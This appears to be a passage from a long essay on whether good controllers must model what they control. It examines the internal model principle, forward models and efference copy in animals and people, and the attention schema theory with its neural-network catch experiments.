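The charge is more damaging to the idea that a controller must be *using* a model if it satisfies the theorem. Thobani imagines a bicycle with a suspension spring on ground that gradually levels out. With the ground as exosystem, the spring as controller and a level frame as the goal, all the assumptions hold, and the spring's length mirrors the height of the ground. But the spring mirrors the ground only because the ground is pressing on the wheel at that moment, so nobody could run the spring by itself to predict the ground ahead. *Seven ways to improve the internal model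 principle*, a critique by a researcher who wanted to apply the principle to agents, uses the example of two accurate clocks in different towns. The clocks mirror each other and meet the conditions, yet neither controls anything, and moving the hands of one has no effect on the other.

The same critique objects that in many real control systems the error never quite reaches zero, and the controller goes on correcting itself from observations. The proportional controller with a gain of 99 contains no integrator and leaves an error of about 0.01. It is competent for many purposes, but the theorem does not apply to it, and so does not show that every competent controller contains a model of what it controls.

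### Zero error without zero information

Conant and Ashby say that a regulator driven by error cannot reduce the entropy of the outcome to zero, because it gets information about the disturbance only when there is some error. The platform's controller appears to contradict this, since it responds only to error, yet the error stays at zero after at most one wrong step.

The two results differ in what they assume about the disturbance. If a coin toss decided each push, the controller would have to choose its own push without any information about the next toss, and it would be wrong half the time. The error would then have an entropy of at least one bit on every step, for any controller. When the pushes follow a fixed rule, the controller can infer everything it needs from an error at the start, a process that Baltieri and colleagues interpret in Bayesian terms. Later pushes add no information,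 so the controller loses nothing when it stops receiving any.

Most real disturbances combine regular and random parts. A ship at anchor might meet both a swell with a steady period and random gusts of wind. A controller with an oscillator tuned to the swell could cancel the swell's effect, but without a wind sensor it could respond to a gust only after the gust had moved the ship.

### A system nobody has divided into parts

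The theorems so far assume that the controller is already separated from the plant. This separation is easy for an engineer, but in a living cell it is often unclear where one ends and the other begins. Sontag proves a version that starts from an undivided system. The system receives an input u from some class of signals, such as all constants, and its output y returns to zero for every signal in the class. Under certain conditions, one can then rewrite the system's equations as two blocks. The first block receives u directly, while the second receives only y from outside itself and can generate every signal in the class when y is zero.

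The earlier plant and integrator show how this works. Suppose someone knows only how the combined system responds to the disturbance, which in engineers' notation is ks/(s² + s + k). Turning this fraction upside down and dividing gives

(s² + s + k)/(ks) = (s + 1)/k + 1/s

The first term on the right is the inverse of the plant k/(s+1), and the second is the integrator. We have inferred an internal model from the overall behaviour without inspecting the controller. In the linear case, *Adaptation Implies Internal Model* (Sontag, 2002) also shows that the second block contains the exosystem's equations in full. But the blocks come from a change of variables, so the model need not be a separate physical component.

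Instead of robustness, Sontag assumes that sudden changes in the input show up in the output, at least briefly. Some such condition is necessary, because a system whose output is always zero meets the goal and need not contain a model. The condition excludes the sealed room that stayed at 20 degrees in all weathers, which is a system of this kind but qualifies as containing a model under the good regulator theorem. Car designers would want a suspension that never let passengers notice a bump, but a cell often has to detect a change before it returns to normal, as Sontag observes.

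The standard example is chemotaxis, movement in response to chemicals, in the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. When the concentration of a nutrient rises, the activity of the cell's signalling system changes, but it returns to its old level if the new concentration lasts, so the cell can detect a further change. *Autonomous and Assisted Control for Synthetic Microbiology* describes how the cell's receptors become less sensitive when the nutrient concentration increases, which lets the cell sense nutrients over a wide range of concentrations.

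Yi and colleagues explained this in 2000 as integral feedback, according to *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations of protein level and activity*. A molecule's concentration can act as an integrator if the output controls how fast the cell makes the molecule, while the cell breaks it down at a fixed rate. The concentration then holds steady only at the one value of the output where production equals breakdown. Until the output reaches that value, the concentration accumulates the error. In *E. coli*, the enzymes CheR and CheB do a similar job by adding small chemical tags (methyl groups) to the receptors and removing them. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* finds that the key properties of the response depend only on this tagging, not on how the signal travels from the receptors to the motors.

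In one mathematical model of chemotaxis, Sontag finds the integrator by adding two receptor concentrations, whose sum changes at a rate equal to the error. As Sontag says, there is then no point in applying the theorem, because the internal model is already explicit.

This is a model in a very thin sense. It contains the rule "the concentration stays as it is" and one running total, but no map of the surroundings and no information about the flagella that drive the cell or the motors that turn them. Sontag suggests that circadian clocks might similarly be internal models of day and night, which would make them a biological counterpart of the oscillator.

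Real cells may not follow even the simple rule. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare and that near-perfect adaptation might be good enough. A leaky integrator can produce near-perfect adaptation. If the earlier controller follows du/dt = −y − 0.1u, its total slowly drains away and u settles at −10y. This leaves the same error as a proportional controller with a gain of 10, about 0.09 when k = 1. If a cell can tolerate such an error, the principle does not require it to contain an exact copy of anything.

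### When part of the body is the exosystem

In all these versions, the controller copies the exosystem. An embodied controller's body is normally the plant, and the principle does not require a copy of the plant. The robust version describes controllers that succeed with many different plants and contain no information about which one they are attached to. In the ordinary case, the principle therefore does not support link 3 of the argument, the step from controlling a body to modelling it. The design does use some information about the body, such as the sign of its response or the adjustment that keeps the loop stable, but the theorem does not show that this information amounts to a dynamic copy.

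Part of the body can still act on the loop as if from outside. The robot arm's integral term is a borderline case. It settles at a torque that balances the arm's own weight, but it would settle at the same value if the link weighed nothing and an equivalent load hung from it.

A rhythm that the body produces by itself is a clearer case. Suppose the fan that cools the arm's motor is slightly out of balance and turns 20 times a second, shaking the arm at the same frequency. If the fan has its own power supply and nothing the controller does affects its speed, it counts as an exosystem even though it sits on the arm. The controller needs an oscillator with the fan's frequency to remove the shaking completely using error feedback alone, and to keep doing so as the arm's properties vary. That oscillator is a dynamic copy of a process in the robot's own body.

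The copy contains the frequency of the shaking, and its current state contains the strength and timing. It doesn't identify the vibration as the robot's own, so the same oscillator would cancel the same shaking from a fan on the next bench. The principle requires this copy only if the robot's fan runs independently of the arm. If the fan slowed whenever the arm's motor drew a large current, it would be part of the plant instead. An animal's heartbeat is an intermediate case, since it shakes the body rhythmically but speeds up when the animal exerts itself.

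A controller's own processing cannot be its exosystem, because the exosystem has to run unaffected by the loop. Even a swimming bacterium does not fully meet this condition. Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014), in *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, point out that each turn the cell makes affects the signals it receives next. Its input therefore depends partly on its own behaviour, and the internal model principle does not settle whether such a controller needs to predict the effects of its actions.

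## Forward models and efference copy: the case from motor neuroscience

An animal changes what it senses when it moves, as a swimming bacterium does when it turns. If you turn your head to the left, the view sweeps to the right, as it would if the room turned to the right around you. In *Learning to generalize*, Longtin (2019) asks how we can tell whether our head or eyes moved or our surroundings did. An animal that could not tell would treat each of its own movements as a disturbance and try to undo it.

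A moving animal also has to act on old information, because nerves and brain circuits take time to carry and process signals. In *A control engineering perspective on the advantages of efference copies*, Campbell, Lin and Krapp (2025) cite a delay of about 160 milliseconds between a visual signal and the arm movement that responds to it. Top table-tennis players complete a forehand topspin stroke in less than 200 milliseconds, measured from the start of the racket's acceleration to impact.

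Many neuroscientists think that brains solve both problems with a forward model, which predicts a movement or sensation from an efference copy (a copy of the motor command) and an estimate of the body's state. A forward model of an arm models part of the animal's own body, so it would support link 3 of the argument, the step from controlling a body to modelling it, much more directly than the two theorems do.

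### What a delay costs

If sensory feedback lags by 100 milliseconds, a hand moving at 1 metre per second is always 10 centimetres ahead of its sensed position.

The lag also limits how strongly a controller can react. Let x be the hand's distance from a target, and suppose that the command u sets the hand's speed, so that dx/dt = u. (Engineers say that such a plant integrates its command.) With a delay T, a proportional controller has to use an old distance:

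u(t) = −k·x(t − T)

Without the delay, any positive gain k brings the hand to the target, and a higher gain brings it there sooner. With the delay T, the error dies out only if kT is less than π/2. When kT equals π/2, the hand swings back and forth forever. The delay is then a quarter of a full cycle, so the command is strongest just as the hand passes the target and pushes it onwards.

For a delay of 0.15 seconds, k has to stay below about 10.5 per second, but the hand overshoots at much lower gains. Suppose the hand starts at rest 10 centimetres from the target and k is 10. The controller commands a speed of 100 centimetres per second for the first 0.15 seconds, because the sensed distance is still 10 centimetres. By then the hand is 5 centimetres past the target. The hand avoids overshoot only if k is no more than 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718, which gives a limit of about 2.5 per second.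 At that gain, the hand needs more than half a second to come within a centimetre of the target.

A controller with a record of its own recent commands can do better. The hand's present position is its position 0.15 seconds ago plus whatever the commands since then have added:

x̂(t) = x(t − T) + (the sum of u over the last T seconds)

If the controller uses this estimate, x̂, in place of the old distance, the delay no longer affects the loop, and any gain is stable. With k at 10, the hand comes within a centimetre of the target in 0.23 seconds and does not overshoot. The record of commands is an efference copy, and the rule that the commands add up to a change of position is a very small forward model. The rule doesn't have to be exact. If tired muscles deliver only 80 per cent of the commanded speed, the loop is still stable at any gain.

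Prediction does not help in the first moments after an unexpected push to the arm. The record of commands does not include the push, so the controller cannot begin to respond until the feedback delay has passed. Campbell and colleagues show this for three designs: ordinary feedback, a Smith predictor (which runs its feedback on a model of the plant without the delay) and a design based on insects. The three reject disturbances about equally well when they use the same feedback controller.

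The designs differ when the animal or machine wants to change its own state. The insect design has one filter that converts a desired change directly into a motor command and another that converts it into an expected sensor response. It subtracts the expected response from the actual one, so its feedback loop responds only to the unexpected part. Campbell and colleagues simulated the three designs on 36 combinations of plant and sensor delay. As the delay rose from 0 to 100 milliseconds, ordinary feedback's average settling time rose from 0.79 to 1.18 seconds. The Smith predictor averaged 0.84 seconds and the insect design 0.20.

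Most of that speed comes from the direct command, which is sent without waiting for sensory feedback. The subtraction keeps the feedback loop from counteracting that command. Campbell and colleagues list other arrangements that in theory follow a desired change equally well, including one that cancels the unwanted correction at the muscles and leaves the sensory signal alone. So an animal's speed alone doesn't show that it predicts its sensations. Testing whether it does requires experiments that interfere with the senses or record from nerve cells.

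### The reafference principle

In 1950, the German researchers von Holst and Mittelstaedt proposed that the nervous system handles self-caused sensation by subtraction. They used "reafference" for sensation that an animal causes by moving and "exafference" for sensation with an outside cause. Sperry, in the United States, independently proposed much the same idea that year under the name "corollary discharge", as *A History of Corollary Discharge* recounts.

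Their best-known case is a reflex that steadies a fly's gaze. If the landscape sweeps left across the fly's eyes, the fly has probably drifted right, and the reflex turns it back. But a fly that turns right on purpose, at 100 degrees per second, sees the same leftward sweep. According to the reafference principle, the nervous system uses the efference copy to produce an expected leftward sweep of 100 degrees per second, then subtracts it from the sweep the eyes detect. The difference is zero, so the reflex does not oppose the turn. If a gust turns the fly right by another 20 degrees per second, the difference is 20 degrees per second, and the reflex corrects for it.

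Von Holst and Mittelstaedt tested the idea by rotating a fly's head 180 degrees about its long axis, which reversed the sweep of the image. Once the fly began to turn in either direction, it kept circling. On their account, the actual sweep now has the opposite sign to the expected sweep, so subtracting the expected sweep doubles the signal instead of cancelling it. If the fly turns right at 100 degrees per second, the reflex responds as if it had drifted left at 200 degrees per second, and turns it further to the right.

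The circling counts against a simpler theory, that the nervous system switches the reflex off during voluntary movement. A fly with its reflex off would turn normally even with its vision reversed. But the circling alone does not prove subtraction, because a reflex with reversed input and no subtraction would also make the fly circle, though less strongly. The case for subtraction also depends on the normal fly, which turns freely even though the experiment suggests that its reflex is still working.

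### Predicting, then correcting

A forward model predicts the movement that a command will produce. An inverse model computes the command that would produce a desired movement. The robot arm's torque equation can serve as either, depending on whether the controller solves it for acceleration or for torque.

An inverse model is harder to learn than a forward model. Wolpert et al. (1998) explain in *Internal models* that the natural training signal would be the error in the motor command, but the brain can't compute that error without the correct command, which is what the model has to learn to produce. The brain instead senses an error, such as the hand being too far to the left, and has to convert it into an error in the motor command. A forward model's training signal is directly available, since it is the difference between the expected sensation and the actual one.

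Forward models have several possible uses. Wolpert, Ghahramani and Jordan (1995), in *Internal Model for Sensorimotor Integration*, list bridging delays, cancelling self-caused sensation, converting sensory errors into command errors, and rehearsing actions without carrying them out. They tested a further use, estimating the present state of the body. The estimator in their simulation is a Kalman filter, a standard method in engineering for combining a prediction with noisy measurements:

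dx̂/dt = A·x̂ + B·u + K·(y − C·x̂)

Here x̂ is the estimated position and velocity of the hand, u is the force on it and y is the sensory signal. The matrix A describes how the hand moves without this force, B how the force changes its motion, and C the sensory signal expected for a given state. The terms A·x̂ + B·u form the forward model. The last term corrects the estimate using the difference between the actual and expected sensory signals, multiplied by the gain K.

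Suppose a single step has one quantity to estimate, the position of the hand. The forward model predicts 12 centimetres and the senses indicate 11. If the prediction has a variance of 1 square centimetre and the sensory measurement a variance of 3, the best weight for the correction is 1/(1 + 3), or a quarter. The estimate therefore moves a quarter of the way from the prediction to the sensed position, which gives 11.75 centimetres.

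### A hand in the dark

In the experiment Wolpert and colleagues reported in 1995, eight men each made 300 movements. Each man gripped a handle that could move only along a straight line in front of him. He saw his arm for two seconds before the light went out, then moved his hand slowly left or right until he heard a tone, between 0 and 30 centimetres from the start. Motors in the handle pushed his hand along on some trials and resisted it on others. At the end of each movement, he used his other hand to place a cursor where he thought his unseen thumb was. *Forward dynamic models in human motor control*, a parallel account by Wolpert, Ghahramani and Jordan, gives the motors' force as 0.3 newtons. The 1995 paper gives 3 newtons, which is more than the total force in its simulation.

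The men overestimated how far they had moved. The average error grew to 0.9 centimetres after one second of movement and then slowly declined. The variance of their estimates also grew for about a second, then levelled off at about 2 square centimetres. The helping force increased the average error and the resisting force reduced it, but neither changed the variance.

Wolpert and colleagues compared three explanations. If the brain estimated the arm's position only by adding up its motor commands, the average error and the variance would keep growing. If it used only proprioception, the sense of position from muscles and joints, the forces should not have shifted the average error as they did. A Kalman filter with a forward model reproduced the whole pattern. Early in the movement, the filter's estimate depends mostly on prediction, because the participant has just seen his arm. Errors in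 the prediction then accumulate until sensory correction balances them.

The experiment is good evidence that people combine commands with sensation, but weaker evidence for the details of the filter. To get the overestimate, Wolpert and colleagues had to assume that the brain's forward model exaggerates the effect of force by 40 per cent, and they chose several other numbers by trial and error. They report that the general shape of the curves did not depend much on these choices. The task was also slow, and the men reported where a hand was after it had stopped, so the experiment supports a forward model in estimation but only indirectly in the control of fast movements.

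The theory makes testable predictions. The average error and the variance should both grow steadily without proprioception, and people should underestimate the distance without a forward model. Wolpert and colleagues proposed testing these predictions in patients who have lost proprioception and in patients with damage to the cerebellum, which researchers had suggested as the site of the forward model.

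### Prediction or a closed gate

An efference copy could simply turn a sense down during movement, as you might cover a microphone before you cough. This is much cruder than feeding a prediction, because it requires only a signal that a movement is under way, not information about what the movement will feel like. *Timing Actions to Avoid Refractoriness* confirms that some corollary discharges are simple inhibitory or facilitatory events, while others are plastic and produce a mirror image of earlier sensory input.

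Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith's work on tickling helps distinguish a gate that dulls all touch during movement from a prediction of the touch itself. A person moved a robot with one hand, and a second robot stroked the other palm with the same movement. People found this less ticklish than a touch they did not control, but it became more ticklish when the robots delayed the touch by a fraction of a second. A gate should have dulled the delayed touch too, since the person was still moving. This suggests that the brain compares the touch with an expectation about its timing.

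Electric fish provide more direct evidence, because researchers can record from the cells that do the cancelling. African mormyrids produce weak electric pulses, which also excite the receptors they use to detect other animals' faint fields. Bell found that the cancelling signal in these fish is learned. In such experiments, researchers use a drug to silence the electric organ while leaving the motor command intact, then supply an artificial pulse after each command. The cell's response shrinks over several minutes. When the researchers then withhold the artificial pulse, the command alone produces a "negative image", roughly the opposite of the original response. A fixed gate could not do this, because the negative image depends on what the fish has recently sensed after its own commands.

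Dempsey, Abbott and Sawtell (2019), in *Generalization of learned responses in the mormyrid electrosensory lobe*, asked whether negative images still work when the fish changes its behaviour. A resting fish produces slow, regular pulses, but it speeds them up to forage or flee, when interference would do the most harm. Cells that had learned at low pulse rates still cancelled the interference accurately at high ones. Dempsey and colleagues tested only an abrupt jump from low to high rates.

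Another group of electric fish, the pulse gymnotiforms, have no corollary discharge from the electric command to the early stages of sensing. *Timing Actions to Avoid Refractoriness* describes how they instead adapt their actions to suit a fixed sensory filter. So even dealing with self-caused sensation does not always require prediction.

In fruit flies, researchers have found signs of both prediction and gating. Kim, Fitzgerald and Maimon reported in 2015 that, during rapid turns in flight, a silencing signal from the motor system reaches a nerve cell involved in the gaze reflex. Kim, Fenk and colleagues (2016), in *Direction-specific silencing of the Drosophila gaze stabilization system*, then recorded from nine kinds of visual cell in the same system. Campbell and colleagues report that the signal's size varied between cells in proportion to the image motion expected for each. A signal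 that merely shut down vision would not need to match the cells in this way. Fenk and colleagues later found no such cancellation when the fly was responding to an external disturbance. That fits the reafference principle, since a fly that cancelled the visual effects of a gust could not correct for them.

Fischer and Schnell (2022), in *Multiple mechanisms mediate the suppression of motion vision during escape maneuvers*, used a looming shape to trigger escape turns. They found that an inhibitory signal suppressed excitatory responses to motion in only some of the cells, and did so during turns in both directions. A signal that is the same for left and right turns cannot indicate which way the image is about to move. Finding an efference copy is therefore not enough to establish a forward model, and researchers also have to show that the signal varies with the expected sensation.

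### Chasing prey

An animal that intercepts moving prey seems to need to predict both its own movements and the prey's. Dragonflies catch between 83 and 97 per cent of the prey they pursue, according to *Flight of the dragonflies and damselflies*, and they fly towards where the prey is going to be. Mischiati and colleagues (2015) tracked the heads and bodies of dragonflies in flight and concluded that dragonflies use models of their own bodies and of the prey's motion for most of their steering, and use vision to react when the prey does something unexpected. One reason was that the head turned to keep the prey in view as the body rotated beneath it, rather than turning only after the prey's image had slipped across the eye.

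Interception alone is weaker evidence of prediction than it looks, because a hunter can reach its prey's future position without computing it. If the direction to the prey stays constant while the distance shrinks, the two are on a collision course. A hunter can therefore turn at a rate proportional to the rate at which that direction changes, a rule that engineers call proportional navigation. *Interception by two predatory fly species* (Fabian, Sumner and colleagues, 2018) reports that a feedback controller of this kind explains the flights of robber flies and killer flies, reconstructed in three dimensions.

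Dragonflies seem to use a more complicated strategy, but researchers have not agreed on what it is. Chance (2019), in *Strategies of dragonfly interception*, notes that dragonflies hold a constant bearing only briefly before capture, and that nobody has yet described their strategy in full. *Flight of the dragonflies and damselflies* describes a simplification in which the dragonfly lines up its body with the prey's flight path and keeps the prey within a cone of about 50 degrees overhead. This makes the chase a two-dimensional problem.

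*Fish couple forecasting with feedback control to chase and capture moving prey* finds that the animals' behaviour is most consistent with separate forecasts of their own motion and their prey's. Forecasting their own motion would compensate for the sensory delay and let the fish subtract their own movement from what they see, leaving the movement of the prey. The evidence for this self-prediction is behavioural, and a forward model is a proposed explanation for it. In people, *Flexible prediction of opponent motion with internal representation in interception behavior* reports that pursuers sometimes change direction before they could have perceived a turn by the person they are chasing, or even when no turn occurs. This shows that people predict an opponent's motion, but not that they model their own bodies.

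### Whether learning to move uses the forward model

When an experimenter rotates the path of a cursor that represents a person's hidden hand, the person gradually adjusts the direction of their reaches. Part of this adjustment is unconscious and persists when the person tries to aim straight at the target. The usual explanation is that the brain updates its forward model and then uses the new model to plan the next reach. In *Did We Get Sensorimotor Adaptation Wrong?*, Hadjiosif, Krakauer and Haith (2021) question the second step. They propose that errors directly adjust the policy, the rule that turns a target into a movement.

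With a rotated cursor the two theories predict nearly the same behaviour, so Hadjiosif and colleagues used a mirror reversal, which shows a hand on the right as a cursor on the left. Suppose the target is 10 degrees to the right and the person reaches straight for it. The cursor appears 10 degrees to the left, an error of 20 degrees. If the policy corrects a tenth of the error in the usual direction, the next reach goes to 12 degrees on the right and the error grows to 22 degrees. The error keeps growing by a tenth on each trial, whereas under a 20-degree rotation the same rule would shrink it by a tenth each time.

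Across three experiments with 47 people, unconscious adaptation did make the errors larger. That alone does not decide between the theories, since planning with a faulty forward model could also go wrong under a mirror reversal. But Hadjiosif and colleagues found that how the adaptation developed over time and differed between targets matched direct updating of the policy, not planning with an updated forward model.

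They accept that forward models exist and help the brain keep track of the body, so their argument doesn't affect the example of the hand in the dark. But they dispute whether people use such a model to choose movements. This matters for link 1 because, if they are right, a person's body model might be like the predictive model that a robot arm stores but never uses.

More recent experiments have complicated this account. In *Evidence for an efferent-based prediction contributing to implicit motor adaptation* (Szarka, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 21 people "reached" by pushing on a handle that did not move. Whichever way they pushed, the cursor went 15 degrees to one side of the target, and they knew to ignore it. Their pushes still drifted an average of 40.8 degrees in the opposite direction. Among twelve people who made real reaching movements with the same cursor, the drift was only 11.9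 degrees.

Szarka and colleagues infer that the error driving adaptation depends partly on an outcome expected from the motor command, because the hand never moved to a place where proprioception could have supplied that expectation. They also point out that people with little or no proprioception adapt about as much as others do. However, during a real reach, proprioception signals that the hand is off course, which may limit the drift. Pushing on a fixed handle removes that limit, so the drift could grow larger whether or not the brain predicts anything. The researchers also acknowledge that force and touch still provided some feedback.

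Unconscious adaptation may also involve more than one process. In *Implicit sensorimotor adaptation comprises distinct mechanisms for action selection and execution*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2026) did not show people the cursor until 1.5 seconds after each movement. Earlier work had found that this delay essentially abolishes the recalibration that depends on sensory prediction errors. Participants still reached 10 to 14 degrees off target when told to stop compensating and aim straight. This deviation depended on what they believed had caused their errors. It was larger in a group told that repeated movements tend to drift, and smaller in a group told in advance how the experimenters would rotate the cursor. People seem to attribute part of an error to their own bodies and part to the outside world, and to keep correcting for the part they attribute to themselves.

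Evidence from mirror reversals is also mixed. In *Implicit processes do not contribute to learning to reach*, Heirani Moghaddam, Cressman and Manson (2026) tested 42 people, half with a 20-degree rotation and half with a mirror reversal of similar size. They concluded that unconscious processes do not help people learn the small reversal. This agrees with Hadjiosif and colleagues that unconscious adaptation does not learn to undo a mirror, but it does not show which mechanism is responsible, so the dispute over planning is still open.

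### Threshold control

Feldman rejects the efference copy, at least in its original form. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt meant a copy of the signals that nerve cells in the spinal cord send to the muscles. Suppose your arm rests on a table with its muscles relaxed, and you move it and let it relax somewhere else. The signals to the muscles are zero in both positions, and so is the copy, but the sensations from the arm differ. As *Understanding and Synergy* sets out the objection, the copy therefore cannot predict the change in sensation.

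This objection applies to a device that compares the present command with the present sensation, but not to the estimator for the hand in the dark, which adds the effect of each command to its previous estimate. By the time the arm relaxes and u returns to zero, the estimator has already used the nonzero commands that moved the arm, so its estimate stays at the new position.

In Feldman's own theory, threshold control, the brain sets a threshold length for each muscle. A muscle stretched beyond its threshold contracts, and the limb comes to rest where the muscles and the outside forces balance. To move an arm, the brain shifts the thresholds, and reflexes and mechanics produce the forces, so the brain never has to calculate a torque. *Postural adjustments to self-triggered perturbations under conditions of changes in body orientation* adds an argument, which goes back to the physiologist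 Nikolai Bernstein, that the nervous system could not dictate the mechanics of a movement even in principle, because it cannot fully predict the state of the body or the forces on it.

Threshold control would make detailed inverse models unnecessary for many movements. But an animal still has to find thresholds that bring its limbs to the right places, and *How the credit assignment problems in motor control could be solved* says it has to learn them. It learns at least a mapping from desired positions to thresholds, which depends on its body. Reflexes also take time, so threshold control does not remove the problem of delay, although the springiness of muscle resists a push immediately.

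The evidence for threshold control is in dispute. *The equilibrium point hypothesis revisited* re-examines three influential papers and finds that other mechanisms explain the same results, often more simply. A related theory, active inference, gives up computed motor commands but keeps prediction. *Predictions not commands* explains that the brain sends out predictions of the sensations a movement will produce, and reflexes turn these predictions into muscle activity. So one can reject the efference copy as von Holst and Mittelstaedt described it without rejecting forward prediction.

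### What the predictions are about

The models in these experiments describe bodies. The estimator for the hand contains a mass of 4 kilograms, some friction and the relation between force and motion. The electric fish's negative image contains the usual sensory effect of its own pulse. Neither includes the computations that produce the command. The same question arises for robots that learn models of their own limbs. Theories that the brain must model its own attention need further arguments.

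The insect design of Campbell and colleagues comes closer to including a model of the controller. Its filter for predicting the sensor response starts from the desired change, so it has to reproduce the combined effect of the body, the sensors and the filter that issues commands, which is part of the controller. But an equivalent design starts the prediction from the motor command, as the original idea of an efference copy suggests, and needs to model only the body and the sensors. In theory, the two designs follow a desired change equally well. Campbell and colleagues see a practical difficulty with the second when the body is unstable, because its prediction filter would be unstable too.

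The other detail is the gain K in the Kalman filter. The filter calculates how uncertain its own estimate is in order to set K, and this uncertainty is, in a modest sense, information about its own processing. The hand experiment does not show that people have this information, because a filter with a constant gain would also produce a variance that rises from zero and levels off. Wolpert and colleagues chose a varying gain because it gives the best estimates, but a controller can do well enough with less accurate ones.

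How much a controller needs prediction depends on how fast it has to react compared with its delay. Suppose a heating system corrects a room's temperature at a rate k of 1 per hour, with a sensor delay T of one minute, and the room is modelled as an integrator of the heating command. Then kT is about 0.017, less than a ninetieth of the limit of π/2, and simple feedback is enough. A person who has to correct an arm's movement within a fifth of a second does not have that much margin.

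Even there, the forward model need not be a separate part of the controller. The predictive controller for the hand can be written as a single rule:

u(t) = −k·x(t − T) − k·(the sum of u over the last T seconds)

The rule takes an old sensation and some recent commands and returns a new command. Training could produce it by adjusting the policy directly, as Hadjiosif and colleagues describe, without a separate step that computes a predicted position. The relative weights of the sensation and command terms would still contain the information about the body. If the same commands moved the hand twice as far, the command term would need twice the weight.

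## The claim that controllers must model their own attention and bodily state

A forward model of the arm contains information about the agent's body, but people rarely mean their limbs when they talk about the self. A brain also controls things closer to what people usually mean by the self. It selects which sights and sounds to process in depth, keeps blood temperature and sugar within narrow limits, and restrains behavior that would have bad consequences for the agent. If every good controller contains a model of what it controls, then a good controller of attention contains a model of attention. Because attention is part of an agent's own processing, this would be a self-model in a stronger sense than a model of the body, and an AI system without limbs might need one too.

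The argument also works better for attention than for a limb of fixed weight. As the example of the worn heater showed, the good regulator theorem supports modelling part of the agent only if that part varies and its state affects which action is best. Attention meets both conditions, because it keeps moving and the command needed to move it to a target depends on where it is now.

### Attention schema theory

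A sudden flash can attract a person's attention, but the person can also direct it from one thing to another. Since 2011, the Princeton neuroscientist Michael Graziano and his colleagues have proposed that the brain directs attention using an attention schema, a simplified model of what attention does, where it is now and where it is likely to go next. They named it after the body schema, the brain's model of the body's shape and posture.

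Supporters state the premise with varying strength. Graziano and Webb (2015), in *The attention schema theory*, write that control "is improved when the brain has access to a simplified model of attention itself". According to *Illusionism Big and Small*, the brain needs a model of the arm and "may need a model of attention". Wilterson and Graziano (2021), in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, call it a general principle of engineering that "any good controller requires a model of the thing it controls". *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing consciousness in AI, states without qualification that the brain "needs" the schema.

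Experiments can support the claim that a model improves control, but the claim that control requires a model needs a proof. Wilterson and Graziano cite Conant and Ashby's theorem and the internal model principle for this stronger claim. But the theorem yields at most a mapping model, and the principle requires a dynamic copy only of a process that the controller cannot influence, so it doesn't apply to attention, which the controller does influence. Their other citation is a textbook on model predictive control, a method in which engineers build a predictive model into the controller.

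The evidence from people concerns stimuli they do not consciously see. Such a stimulus can still attract attention, but Wilterson and Graziano report that people then cannot keep their attention on it, suppress it when it distracts them, or shift attention to one side of it when that would help. Graziano explains this by identifying awareness with the contents of the schema. On his account, you say you are aware of an apple because your brain has modelled its own attention to the apple, and awareness seems non-physical because the model leaves out the neurons.

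*Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* (2026) points out that explaining why a model would help control attention does not yet explain why its contents would produce judgements of awareness. The evidence from unseen stimuli depends on that link, because it shows that control fails without awareness, and this is evidence about models only if a lack of awareness means a lack of a model. In an artificial network, researchers can remove the model directly instead of inferring its absence from a lack of awareness.

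### A spotlight and a falling ball

Wilterson and Graziano trained a small neural network to play catch on a 10-by-10 pixel grid. The ball is a black pixel that appears in the top row and falls one row per step. It moves diagonally at first and then straight down, so its starting point does not reveal where it will land. Random noise turns about half the other pixels black at every step, which nearly hides the ball. Only a 3-by-3 pixel window, the spotlight, is free of noise. It starts on the ball, and the agent can move it one pixel per step in any of eight directions. The agent also moves a paddle along the bottom row.

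The attention schema is a second grid of the same size, with a black square showing where the spotlight is. It does not show the ball. The researchers supplied this grid, so the agent did not have to build it.

On each of the ten steps, the agent gained half a point if the spotlight contained the ball and lost half a point if it did not, for a maximum tracking score of 5. It also gained 2 points for catching the ball or lost 2 for missing it. Wilterson and Graziano trained five copies of the agent from different random starting weights, each on 150,000 games. With the schema, the agents scored about 3.5 for tracking and 0.8 for catching, which means that the spotlight contained the ball on about 8.5 of the ten steps and the paddle caught about 70 per cent of the balls.

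When Wilterson and Graziano blanked the second grid after training, both scores fell sharply. That alone is weak evidence, since a network that has learned to use an input will usually do badly without it. So they also trained agents with the grid blank from the start. These agents scored only about 0.4 for tracking, or 5.4 steps in ten, and were also poor at catching.

One objection is that the agents without a schema lacked the information they needed. Wilterson and Graziano reply that the main grid already reveals the spotlight's position, because the spotlight is the one patch without noise. This is true in principle, but the patch is hard to find. At most one of the spotlight's nine pixels is black, but about one in fifty random patches also fits that description, and patches that partly overlap the spotlight fit it much more often. Since the spotlight can be in 64 places, a single image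 will often leave several candidates.

An agent could work out the position by adding up its own commands, as the controller of the delayed hand did. But the memory that Wilterson and Graziano gave their agent contained past images, not past commands. The second grid supplied the position instead, and an engineer might well call it a position sensor. The experiment shows that an agent steering its attention benefits greatly from a signal of where its attention is. It is weaker evidence about predictive models, because Wilterson and Graziano infer only from the agent's success at the game that it must have learned a predictive part of the schema and stored it in the network's weights.

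They accept that a larger network, or one with more training, might have learned the game without the second grid, and they do not claim that every agent needs a schema. They conclude that a schema makes attention drastically easier to control. This is a reasonable reading of their results, but it does not support the general principle they began with.

### An agent that builds its own schema

Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024), in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, asked whether an agent would develop a schema without having one built in. They used a similar game, but the black square on the second grid no longer followed the spotlight. The square started in the same place as the spotlight, but the agent then moved it separately and got no reward for making the two match. The agent had no memory of earlier images. With half the pixels noisy, the average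 scores were as follows.

| The square on the second grid | Tracking (maximum 4) | Catching (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Moved by the agent | 3.74 | 1.73 |
| Tied to the spotlight | 3.73 | 1.77 |
| Moved by the agent in training, then at random | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| Absent throughout training | −0.39 | −0.84 |

The agent did as well with the square it controlled as with a perfect copy of the spotlight, although the square did not track the spotlight exactly. Piefke and colleagues then trained a separate network to identify which of the 64 places the spotlight was in. The network was right 60 per cent of the time from the noisy image alone, and 81 per cent of the time when also given the square. They conclude that a schema can emerge through learning and only has to provide hints.

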